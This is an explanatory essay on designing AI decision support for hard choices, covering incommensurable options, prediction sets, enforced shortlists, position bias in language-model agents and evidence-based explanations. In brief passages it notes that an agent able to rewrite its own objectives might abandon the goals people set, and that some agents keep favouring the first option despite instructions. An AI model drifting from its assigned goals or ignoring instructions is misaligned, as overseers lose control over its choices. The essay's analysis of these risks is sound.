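The other way is Pareto optimisation, which removes every option that another option beats on at least one objective and at least matches on the rest. It leaves the remaining options unranked, including many that any sensible person would reject immediately. In Wang's example, the choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and both options survive because each is better on one objective. The nursery also survives, because it beats the bakery on local services and the garage on jobs, even though it comes last at both weightings in the table. Exactly equal options survive as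 well. One shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, while another finds neither bundle better but doesn't consider them equal. A Pareto method gives the same result for both shoppers.

Measuring how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options doesn't help either. A model might give two options 50% each because they are equal, or because it has too little information.

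Wang thinks this failure causes three problems. The first, the blockage problem, arises because most ethical outlooks include several values but no exact way to weigh them against each other. Even if all the experts were certain that no single weighting of efficiency and fairness was correct, an agent built around one weighting would depart from what they believe. Pure utilitarianism and theories that rank their principles in strict order avoid the problem, but few people want to build systems on either.

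The untrustworthiness problem draws on a story from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang says we would think something was wrong with the student if he had found this choice easy, and that we should be similarly wary of an agent that never finds any choice hard.

The unreliability problem concerns training data. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have already preferred Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it. The booking looks the same in all three cases, so an agent that learns from bookings can't tell which case it was.

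Wang explicitly sets advisers aside and writes about systems that decide, so the argument may apply less to decision support. A loan officer who makes the final choice can notice an open choice that the software missed, provided she sees more than the top-ranked option and its score. This makes the blockage problem much weaker. The untrustworthiness problem was always weak, because people don't distrust a route planner for choosing turns without hesitation. Wang concedes that people have long let ordinary algorithms choose for them without requiring this ability, and replies only that AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised.

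Unreliability is the serious problem for a bank. Suppose its officers have settled open cases for years by funding whichever application arrived first, and bakeries tend to apply early in the year. Software trained on their decisions will learn to favour bakeries, and its recommendations to the next officer will reflect the old habit of funding early applications.

Wang considers asking people who provide training data to mark options as incommensurable, but doubts that enough of them could distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Perhaps they don't need the concept, though. If a loan officer has no preference between two loans, the bank could use the small-improvement test to rule out indifference, and then ask what she would still want to find out, in case she is just unsure.

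Large language models, however, can readily call a choice hard and set out the considerations. Wang regards this as playing the part of someone who is choosing, since the model has no such choice of its own to make. An accurate label would still help the person choosing, but Wang knows of no study showing that these models can tell incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.

The argument also doesn't rule out software that can detect an open choice, and Wang goes on to sketch some that might. The sketch draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible rankings to jurors in a person's head. Wang would build an agent from several weighted sums, each with slightly different weights. The agent would prefer an option only if every weighting ranked it first,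 and would treat the choice as hard if the weightings conflicted. This is essentially the care team's check on its range of admissible weights, done by software. At the bank, the system could weight jobs at 1, 1.5 and 2 times local services. One of these weightings would put the garage first and the other two the bakery, so the system would flag the choice.

The size of a lead at one weighting is a poor guide to whether it would survive another, so flagging every choice with close totals would not reliably identify the open ones. Suppose a second bakery scores 0.03 higher than the first on all three criteria. It would lead the first by three points, the same margin by which the first leads the garage, but it is plainly the better loan because it would keep its lead at any weighting. A rule that flags leads below five points would flag both pairs, and one that flags only leads below two points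 would miss both.

Wang hasn't built or tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single weighted sum. Someone would also still have the power to choose the weightings, so a supplier that included only ratios from 1.3 to 2 would get a unanimous vote for the bakery and no flag.

### Equally accurate models, different advice

The repayment scores in the table are predictions, and they depend on which model the bank uses. Suppose the bank tests two models on 1,000 former borrowers, and each correctly predicts whether 900 of them repaid. The choice between them can still matter, because each model is wrong about 100 people, and they may be different people. If none of the mistakes overlap, the models give opposite predictions for 200 borrowers, a fifth of the total. If they share 40 mistakes, they disagree about 120 borrowers. The models always agree only if they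 share all 100 mistakes. The bank can't tell from the accuracy figures how many they share.

Statisticians call it predictive multiplicity when models that perform equally well overall make conflicting predictions about particular people. The models may differ only in the random numbers used to start their training or in which old records the developers happened to include. For a garage owner among the 120, whether the officer sees "likely to repay" depends on which model was bought, a decision that had nothing to do with him.

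This resembles the problem with weights, but the officer should respond to it differently. The garage will either repay or not, so one of the models is wrong about it, and better evidence might show which, whereas no evidence will show that jobs count 1.5 times as much as local services. Wang similarly distinguishes the proposed set of weightings from robust optimisation, an engineering method that also considers a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct and that we don't know which.

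A screen should therefore show the two kinds of disagreement separately. If it reads "Two equally accurate models disagree about whether the garage will repay," the officer has a reason to call the garage's suppliers. If it reads "Both loans are likely to be repaid, and the order depends on how much jobs count," she can stop researching and decide. If the software merges both kinds into a low confidence score, she won't know whether to keep researching or decide.

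Averaging the models' estimates can hide the disagreement again. If one model estimates a 90% chance that the garage will repay and the other estimates 30%, the average is 60%, the same as if both had estimated 60%. Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right, since models trained on the same records can easily make the same mistakes.

### What to show, and what it costs

Goodman takes the most restrictive position, that AI can't and shouldn't resolve hard choices. He argues on technical grounds that every machine-learning system needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to a single number. Options that are on a par can't be ranked that way, so more computing power won't settle the choice between them.

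Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are good candidates. A system that recommended exactly those people would treat good candidates of both sexes alike, yet it would recommend 60% of the men and only 40% of the women. To equalise the two rates, it would have to pass over good men or recommend women who aren't good candidates. Goodman cites a survey with more than 21 definitions of algorithmic fairness, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three common fairness conditions can't in general all be met, even approximately. He concludes that some conceptions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

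Goodman's conclusion doesn't follow, because one definition can be better than another even when the two conflict, just as the cake example doesn't make it hard to decide about the Holocaust. An employer with a particular legal duty may have decisive reasons for one definition. Wang's sketch also shows that a system can use several objective functions and report that they conflict. Goodman is more persuasive on who should choose. An employer has to defend its idea of fairness to the people it rejects, and it can't do that by saying the idea came with a supplier's software.

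In practice, Goodman's position means the system makes no recommendation when a choice is hard. The loan officer keeps her authority but loses some help. If the system shows her nothing, she may fund whichever file is on top, which is no better than following the software's arbitrary ranking.

Chang also wants people to settle hard choices, but she wants to redesign the software so that it hands those choices to them. In *Human in the Loop!*, as Wang quotes it, she writes that "a machine should halt its processing and await human input." At the bank, the software would report that the bakery and the garage are on a par, and the officer would commit to one of them.

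Wang objects that this would defeat the purpose of many automated systems. For example, a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous. But in decision support a person already makes the final choice, so the objection mostly doesn't apply. The real problems are limited time and inconsistency. An officer who gets dozens of flags a day will start settling them by habit. And if she commits to jobs while a colleague commits to local services, two identical garages can get different answers.

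Wang thinks that to resolve a hard choice, rather than just pick an option, an agent must revise what it wants until it prefers one. People do this, but no known technology lets an AI agent do it in the same way, so on this view the system can't yet settle the choice itself. Building such an agent might also be unwise, because an agent that can rewrite its objectives may stop pursuing the ones people gave it.

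A more modest idea is for software to help the person commit to an option. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can support someone who is creating new will-based reasons for an option. He compares talking to a language model about a decision to talking to a friend or a coach. This suits someone choosing a career better than it suits a loan officer. It also carries a risk that Villiger illustrates with film recommendations. A service can improve its predictions by learning what people like, but it can also show them the same type of film until they like it. A system that helps people find out what they want may similarly determine what they want.

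Another response is to show every eligible option along with what choosing it would give up. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues that did this for liver transplants across a whole country. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance wherever they live, but it increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of versions of the allocation rules using American registry data. One version ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each version, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, distances travelled and the number of transplants at each level of severity. They then discarded any version that was worse than another on some measure and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

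The policymakers could see what they would have to give up for each gain in fairness, which a single score would not have shown. But they had time to study the results, whereas a loan officer with fifteen minutes per file may not be able to compare even three options on three criteria carefully. A display like this can also show only what somebody measured. If the bank never scores how the businesses treat their staff, that won't appear among the trade-offs.

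The bank could also settle the weights before any applications arrive. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply Chang's idea of parity to groups whose members have different interests and amounts of power. They argue that the choice of weights then becomes political, and that developers shouldn't make it on everyone else's behalf. They want the people a system affects to be able to challenge it when developers decide what it is for, what information it uses, what it optimises and how it fits into daily work. Open dissent is essential to their proposal because it shows that the values could have been ranked differently. If the disagreement persists, they want to keep the option of not designing the system.

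For the bank, this could mean asking borrowers, residents and its own staff how much weight to give jobs relative to local services, and then publishing the weights. Similar applicants would get similar treatment, and nobody could adjust the weights to favour a friend's garage. But consultation is slow, and confident people can dominate it. Dobbe and colleagues recognise that it is hard to include enough people to make the result legitimate and still produce requirements that somebody can build. Their framework is conceptual, so we don't yet know whether it produces better systems.

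An agreed ratio also turns back into a hidden weight if the screen doesn't show it. If the doctor in the organ case can see the rule, she can honestly tell patient B's family that A came first under a public rule that subtracts a certain amount for distance and applies to everyone, without claiming that A was the better choice. For organs, using an agreed public rule seems clearly better than asking a tired doctor to commit to one patient at three in the morning. For a patient choosing her own treatment, a public weighting would be an intrusion, and it makes more sense to show her the eligible plans and let her decide.

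### Is a system that often abstains worth having?

Kozlovski points out that a system that abstained in every underdetermined choice could be severely limited if such choices are common. He believes they are, but says researchers still need to establish this with real cases. A bank could roughly estimate its own rate by rerunning last year's applications over its full range of defensible weights and counting how often the winner changes. If the winner changed in one case out of twenty, abstaining would hardly be noticeable, but if it changed in half of them, the bank's old system would have been presenting an arbitrary order as advice about half the time.

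A system can still give the officer useful information without recommending a winner. If twelve businesses apply and the system can show that nine of them lose to the same rival at every defensible weighting, the officer has three files to read instead of twelve. The system can also point out the missing lease, or the ratio at which the bakery and the garage swap ranks.

A recommendation adds less in an open case than it seems to. If neither loan is better, the system can't improve the choice between them. It can only save time or make the officers more consistent, and a published tie-breaking rule can do both. A lottery can too, and Wang notes that it is fast, cheap and perhaps fairer, though many people would find it inappropriate for an important choice. In either case the screen should show how the order was set, for example "Both eligible, order drawn at random", so that the officer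 doesn't mistake it for a judgement about the businesses.

The danger raised in the objection is real, because abstaining is easy to abuse. A cautious designer could set the range of weights so wide that almost every case looked open, and the officers would soon ignore the flag. A supplier could label its difficult predictions as hard choices to protect its accuracy figures. But the temptation to flag too few cases is probably stronger. If staff complain about too many flags, the bank can narrow the range from 1–2 to 1.3–1.7, and the bakery will rank first at every weight in that range. The complaints will stop, but the bank will have decided the question about jobs and local services without asking anyone.

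## Choosing which options the human sees

A system can cut twelve loan applications to three without recommending one of them. Some computer scientists would go further and forbid the loan officer to choose any application the software has removed. There is a serious argument for this restriction, even though it sounds like the worst kind of narrowing, and two large experiments give it some support.

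When a system offers one answer, the person has to judge each time whether to trust it, and can judge badly, as the radiologists who followed wrong advice did. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, point out that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such advice won't make experts less accurate. In their alternative, the software discards the answers it rates as unlikely and the person must pick one of the rest, so the person no longer has to decide when to trust the system. They compare this to the automated systems that stop a pilot from taking certain actions in flight.

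A short list of options helps only if it usually contains the right answer. Adding options makes that more likely but also makes the choice harder, so the designer needs a principled way to set the length.

### How past cases fix the cut-off

Conformal prediction is the usual method. It needs a model that gives every possible answer a probability, and some past cases with known answers, called calibration data. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, set out the recipe:

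1. For each past case, subtract the probability that the model gave the right answer from 1. A score near 1 means the model was badly wrong.
2. Choose α, the share of cases in which the list may miss the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and count up to position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where m is the number of past cases. The score there is the cut-off.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose own score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the cut-off.

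Suppose a skin clinic has nine past patients with confirmed diagnoses, whose scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. The clinic sets α at 0.2. Since 10 × 0.8 is 8, the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.60, and a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 to make the list. For a new patient, the model gives eczema 0.50, psoriasis 0.42 and ringworm 0.08, so the doctor has to choose between eczema and psoriasis. With α at 0.1, the cut-off would be the ninth score, 0.85, and any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 would make the list.

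If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine old ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the clinic sorts all ten scores together. In eight of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains her true diagnosis at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces longer lists.

This guarantee, known as coverage of 1 − α, is only an average over patients and over possible sets of past cases. If 5% of the clinic's patients have ringworm, the software could leave ringworm off every list and still reach 95% coverage. A clinic whose nine past cases happen to be unrepresentative could have coverage well below 80%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore rely on a stronger guarantee, which requires more calibration data but holds with high probability for the particular set in use.

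The promise also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, an assumption that *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) calls fragile in practice. A list can also be empty. If the model gave three diagnoses probabilities of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, none would reach the 0.40 threshold, and the sensible response would be to let the doctor choose from all the diagnoses.

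Coverage doesn't measure whether the doctor picks correctly. But a doctor who must choose from a list that omits the right answer is certain to be wrong. Second opinions can't fix this if every doctor gets the same list. Paat and Shen simulate several experts choosing from one set and combining their answers, but a majority vote can't recover a diagnosis missing from that set.

### Two experiments with enforced lists

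Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested their idea on 2,751 people recruited online, who chose among 16 labels for distorted photographs of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time. In the strict version of the system, participants could choose only from the list. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and pick any label. The strict version did better at every competitive value of α, which suggests that people who chose labels outside the list lost more right answers than they gained.

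*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, an October 2025 paper from the same research group, tested enforced lists on a series of decisions, each affecting the next, rather than on single decisions such as labelling a photograph. Its 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a firefighting game.

The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some on fire. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, and then the fire may spread from the remaining burning tiles to healthy tiles next to them, more easily where the trees are dense. A tile left burning burns itself out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over. An AI agent trained on 150,000 simulated games gives every burning tile a value, and the software greys out the tiles with low values so the player can't select them.

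The software rescales the values so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It admits a tile to the action set, the list of permitted actions, if

scaled score + W ≥ best score − ε

Here ε (epsilon) sets how much freedom the player gets, and W is a small random boost, usually below 0.01. The best tile is always in the set. At ε = 1 the player can choose any tile, and at ε = 0 practically only the best one remains. With W at zero and four burning tiles, the rule gives these sets:

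| Scaled score | ε = 0.1 (needs 0.90) | ε = 0.35 (needs 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | in |
| 0.93 | in | in |
| 0.70 | out | in |
| 0 | out | out |

With the boost, a small change in ε makes only a small change in what players see and in how well they do on average. Without it, the tile that scores 0.93 would never be shown at ε = 0.06 and always be shown at ε = 0.07. The boost means the tile is already shown about a third of the time at 0.06.

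That smoothness lets the researchers search for the best ε without testing every value. They treat the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of many slot machines by playing them. Each value of ε is a machine, and each game is one play. They split the range from 0 to 1 in half and try the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75, for four games each. They drop a half only if its average result is far below the best. Then they split whatever remains and play 16 games at each new midpoint, then 64 in the next round, and so on until the games run out.

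Players did best with an ε of about 0.1, which limited them to tiles the agent rated nearly as highly as its top choice. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the agent's. Even the small margin over the agent is notable, because the pooled experiments showed that people and AI together rarely outperform both people alone and AI alone.

Together, though, the two percentages imply that the agent playing alone would achieve most of the improvement over unaided people. The reward is roughly the number of tiles lost, with a minus sign, so players with the system lost about 30% fewer tiles than players without it, and the agent alone would lose about 28% fewer. If the agent loses 40 tiles in a typical game, adding the human's choice would save about one of them.

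That last tile also comes from the best of many settings, which the researchers identified after seeing the results. Choosing a setting this way tends to exaggerate a small difference, although several settings beat the agent. It would be useful to know how well software would do if it picked at random among the permitted tiles. If it did as well as the players, the gain would not come from human judgement.

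Because ε can be set to give the person full freedom or almost none, the best setting can't do worse on average than either the person or the agent alone. But finding that setting takes a great many results. In one run shown in the paper, the search was allowed 30,000 plays, nearly twice the number of games people actually played, so it must have reused recorded results. A bank that waits years to learn whether a loan was repaid couldn't search this way.

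The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one toy game. The game also favoured enforced lists, because everyone agreed on what counted as success and nobody could act outside the set. This restriction meant the experiment couldn't show what a player with a good reason to choose a grey tile would have done.

### Right alone, wrong with the list

A system that narrows the list of options can raise average accuracy while causing some people to get wrong answers they would have got right with the full list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. For example, a doctor who would have recognised ringworm will get the diagnosis wrong if the only choices are eczema and psoriasis.

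Suppose the skin clinic checks 100 old cases that its doctors diagnosed without help.

| | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis left out |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 72 | 4 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 18 | 6 |

If shortening a list never confuses a doctor who would have found the right diagnosis on the longer one, the system harms exactly four patients. It may help more than four. If the shorter lists lead doctors to the right answer in 8 of the 18 cases, total accuracy rises from 76 to 80.

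Nobody can verify that assumption, because it concerns what the same doctor would have done under two different conditions. The researchers also use a weaker assumption, that doctors do at least as well on average with a shorter list if it still contains the right answer. Experiments can check this one. It allows some of the 72 to go wrong as long as at least as many of the 18 go right. The number of patients harmed could then be from 4 to 22. The researchers admit that the gap between their lower and upper limits is often large.

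Under the stronger assumption, the clinic can measure the harm before exposing any patient to the system, because it needs only the doctors' unaided diagnoses and the lists the software would have made. It can also set a limit on the harm. The method adds one imaginary harmed case for safety, so 4 harmed cases out of 100 become 5 out of 101, or 4.95%, which just meets a limit of 5%. To meet a limit of 1%, the clinic would need at least 99 cases with no harm in any of them.

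Straitouri and colleagues applied this to the photograph data and found that every enforced list shorter than the full one did some harm. They also found a trade-off, because the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

It is unclear how much weight to give this kind of harm. If the clinic rejects the system to protect the four patients, it fails the eight whom the doctors would otherwise misdiagnose, and a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for them. But the clinic will struggle to explain to one of the four that her doctor knew the right diagnosis and the software didn't allow it. The measure also counts all mistakes equally, so a missed melanoma counts the same as a missed wart. And since it is an average, the four could all come from one group of patients, so a clinic should look at who is harmed as well as how many.

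### When the criteria conflict

Every result so far depends on having a right answer or an agreed score. Suppose the bank applies the wildfire rule to its three loan applications. With the supplier's weights, the bakery, garage and nursery have totals of 0.730, 0.700 and 0.670, which rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0. At ε = 0.1, the loan officer sees only the bakery, but if jobs and local services were weighted equally, she would see only the garage. A recommendation would at least have left both businesses on her screen.

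The rescaling exaggerates the differences, since it puts the best and worst options a full point apart even when their totals differ by 0.06. At ε = 0.5 she would see both the bakery and the garage, but the bank has no way to discover that 0.5 is the right setting, because the bandit search needs a reward to maximise and the officers disagree about what that should be.

Prediction sets have the same limitation. To calibrate one, the bank would have to treat some past choices as correct, and the obvious candidates are the loans its officers made. A 90% coverage guarantee would then mean that the list contains the officers' usual choice nine times out of ten, even if that choice reflects an old habit of funding early applicants.

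A filter for open choices should remove an option only if the same rival beats it at every weighting the decision-maker accepts. If the bank accepts any weight on jobs from one to two times the weight on local services, the filter removes only the nursery. This filter will often leave a longer list than the wildfire rule, and the length accurately reflects how much the bank has left undecided.

### Advisory lists and lists the person starts

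In the photograph experiment, people did worse when they could choose options outside the list. This is evidence against making the list advisory, which would let the officer restore the garage herself. But it applies only to tasks like that one, where the participants had no information about the pictures that the model lacked. A doctor has talked to the patient, and the officer may know that the garage's main competitor closed last week. People with this kind of information might leave the list at the right moments, but neither experiment tested that.

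Noorani and colleagues reverse the procedure. The person first proposes a set of plausible answers, and the software then removes some and adds others. The software uses two probability cut-offs, usually a lenient one for the person's proposals and a stricter one for its own additions. Suppose the doctor proposes eczema and ringworm for the patient described earlier. If the software keeps any proposal with a probability of at least 0.05 and adds anything else above 0.30, the final list is eczema, ringworm and psoriasis. Ringworm is on the list only because the doctor proposed it, since its probability is too low for the software to add it.

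The clinic chooses two limits to go with the cut-offs, one on how often the software may remove a right answer that the doctor proposed, and one on how often it may fail to add a right answer that she missed. In tests on images, numerical predictions and written medical cases, the researchers could set these limits so that the joint lists were more likely to contain the right answer than the person's or the software's own lists, or were shorter, or both. They evaluated the lists rather than the decisions people made from them, so it is still unknown whether doctors would diagnose better.

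The method also has to work when people change their behaviour in response to it. A doctor who learns that the software reliably adds psoriasis to the options may stop considering it. A version that adjusts the cut-offs after every case can handle this, but only where the right answer is known soon afterwards.

Involving people in making the list can also make it fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. When the recruiters deliberated more, this made the lists fairer still.

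### Does the order of the list matter?

A complete list can still steer a choice if people favour whatever comes first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes that studies of eye movements and clicks have documented this for search results. It also reports that when people and AI agents each chose from 48 songs, the people favoured early positions more strongly, perhaps because few of them looked through the whole list.

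The order of options seems to affect people less when the list is short. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), order shifted human choices by 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people chose the first of four answers 20.9% of the time when the order was random, slightly below the 25% expected by chance. They chose it 38.2% of the time on one set of science questions, but that figure is less informative because the first answer was always correct, so people who knew the answer would also have chosen it. The order of three files probably has little effect on a loan officer, but an officer with fifty probably won't reach the last ones.

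Order can matter more before the list reaches her, while a language model is choosing what goes on it. If the model picks three applications out of fifty, the order in which it receives them may affect which three she sees, and her screen won't show this. The shopping experiments that found so little effect on people found much larger effects on some AI agents. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, favoured the first product by 90 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku penalised it by 35. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), most models barely reacted to position, and hotels in lower places lost only 2 to 4 points on average, but one model gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) recorded an agent choosing the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when it had little other basis for choosing.

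Many of these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Because models vary, it makes sense for the bank to test the one it uses. Instructions alone may not be enough, since *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that telling agents to ignore position didn't eliminate its effect. The bank can shuffle the fifty applications, run the selection several times, and look for businesses that appear on some shortlists but not others. If the garage makes the list only when its file comes early, there is no real basis for leaving it out.

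### When a language model writes the options

So far the software has chosen from a list that somebody else supplied, but a language model can also write the options itself. If the officer asks how the bank could help the bakery, the model might list a smaller loan, a longer loan and a loan with a guarantor. All three are loans, and the list omits other kinds of help, such as leasing the oven or introducing the baker to a supplier who offers credit.

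Nobody can calculate coverage or counterfactual harm here, because there is no full list to compare with the short one. We can still ask whether language models tend to suggest the same few things. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than ideas from separate people. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI help improved individual pieces of work but reduced variety across people. For a bank, this would mean that each officer gets a sensible set of options but the branch as a whole tries fewer unusual ones.

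The size of the effect is in dispute. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues claimed that models share an "Artificial Hivemind". In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time and supposedly gave just two kinds of answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, but pickpockets, glaciers, candles and dozens of other images also appeared. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. The original paper had no human answers for comparison. It counted two answers as alike if they passed a similarity threshold, but 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed it.

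Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that the models are diverse. Some excess similarity survived their stricter comparison, and four out of five answers using the river metaphor is a high share. Their more useful finding for decision support is that the models already produce unusual answers and that better prompts bring out more of them. Much of the variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave only one, the river's share rose to 85.1%, so an officer who asks for a single suggestion is likely to get the most common one.

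*IDEAFix* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different companies' models remained similar, so consulting a second model may add less variety than it seems to. Nearly all of this evidence comes from creative tasks, and models that produce similar metaphors may not suggest similar care plans. Some similarity is also desirable in medicine, because most patients should get the standard treatment.

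Still, the officer can take some easy precautions. She can write down her own options before reading the model's. She can also ask for options that differ in a specific way, such as one that involves no lending, so that three rewordings of a loan would clearly not meet the request.

### Rules for a shortlist

A shortlist should show what the software removed and why. At the bank, a line under the three remaining files might read "Nine applications removed: four had no accounts, and five ranked below the bakery at every weighting we accept." The officer could click the line to see the nine names. The reason shown has to be the one the software applied. "Low score" is no use to her, because she can't tell from it what fact would have kept the nursery on the list.

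She should be able to restore any of the nine options without a manager's signature and to add new ones, such as splitting the money equally between two businesses.

Some options are worth showing because the software's assessment of them is uncertain. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype for recruiters that shows a second table of candidates whose ranking is especially uncertain. The recruiter can change how many of them appear. A bank could use such a table for young businesses, which a filter would otherwise tend to drop because their records are short.

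A strict list still makes sense where a task has right answers, the person knows nothing the software doesn't, and somebody has measured the harm. Sorting photographs meets these conditions, but lending and most of medicine don't. Even then, the organisation should give people the full list in a random sample of cases, perhaps one in twenty. Their choices will show how often the strict list would have excluded a right answer.

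Where officers can restore options the filter removed, the bank should record which ones they restore and how those choices turn out. If officers keep restoring young businesses that then repay their loans, the bank should change the filter.

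## Choosing between a recommendation and the evidence

Once the loan officer has her three files, the software can help her in two ways. It can recommend one business and explain why (recommendation-driven support), or it can set out the evidence for and against each business without recommending any (hypothesis-driven support). The second approach seems to leave more room for her own judgement, but it may take more of her time, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether it leads to better decisions.

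### Bluster and Prudence

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares the two approaches to two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then gives you the reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and never gives you an answer. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

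Most software that explains its recommendations works like Bluster, giving reasons for its own choice and little help with the others.

Miller traces the problem to a confusion between two questions. When software recommends a diagnosis, a doctor has to work out whether the software is right as well as what is wrong with the patient. The explanation mostly helps her check the software, but Miller would rather help her diagnose the patient. People who face something puzzling usually guess at a few causes, look for evidence about each, and settle on the one that fits best. Software could supply the evidence and let people do the guessing.

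One of the studies behind the proposal followed trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This result is a good reason to show people the evidence against an option, which ordinary explanations leave out. It is a weaker reason to withhold the recommendation, since software could show a first guess and the evidence against it together.

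Miller sketches such a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The screen lists seven conditions, with the three likely ones in bold. If the doctor clicks on basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she sees the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). She can then examine melanoma in the same way. The bold type still narrows the choice a little, but all seven conditions stay on the screen.

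Miller recommends Prudence's approach for infrequent decisions with a fair amount at stake, where the person has time to explore and must answer for the result. Bluster's approach is enough when little is at stake or time is short. Prudence's approach also takes more effort, and Miller expects many people to dislike that, despite the vote at the talk. People who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

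Miller acknowledges that the approach also doesn't help people work out how much each outcome is worth, and this limit matters more for the bank. The approach could show the officer the evidence that the garage will repay its loan, but not whether a repair shop matters more than new jobs. For that she would still need the ratio at which the bakery and the garage swap places in the ranking.

### Putting a weight on each piece of evidence

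A year later Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working method. For a hypothesis h and a feature x of the case, they calculate the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The fraction compares how common the feature is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. If it is equally common in both cases, the logarithm is 0 and the feature isn't evidence for or against the hypothesis. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Observing the feature adds the weight to the log odds of the hypothesis, so the weight measures the evidence separately from how likely the hypothesis was to begin with.

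Suppose the software helps someone judge whether a house will sell for a low, medium or high price, and a third of all houses fall in each band. This house dates from the 1920s and is very well built. The weights below are base-2 logarithms, so +1 means the feature is twice as common among houses in that band as among houses in the other two combined, and +2 means it is four times as common.

| | Low price | Medium price | High price |
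|---|---|---|---|
| Share of houses this old | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Weight of the house's age | +2.00 | −0.81 | −2.00 |
| Share of houses this well built | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Weight of its construction | −2.17 | −0.22 | +1.58 |
| Total | −0.17 | −1.03 | −0.42 |

Houses this old make up 10% of the high band and an average of 40% of the other two bands. They are therefore a quarter as common in the high band, which gives this age a weight of −2.

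The person can then decide how much weight to give each feature. For example, if a model gives a large weight to dense hair in a photograph of skin, a doctor who knows that hair is irrelevant to the diagnosis can ignore it.

The totals can mislead. If age and construction are unrelated within each band, then 6% of the houses in every band have both features (0.6 × 0.1, 0.2 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.6), so the three bands are equally likely. Yet the totals put the low band first and the medium band well behind. Adding the weights, as the formula in the paper does, is exact for two hypotheses but only approximate for three or more, because "not low" then covers two different bands. Showing the totals could therefore make one band look more likely when it isn't, so it is safer to show the separate weights.

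Le and colleagues tried the method on 302 people recruited online. Each judged 12 houses from six features, including age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among the three price bands. Some participants saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw that evidence without being told which band it referred to. The rest saw the evidence about all three bands but no prediction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of people's probabilities, so lower is better.

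| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence only, no label | Evidence about all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
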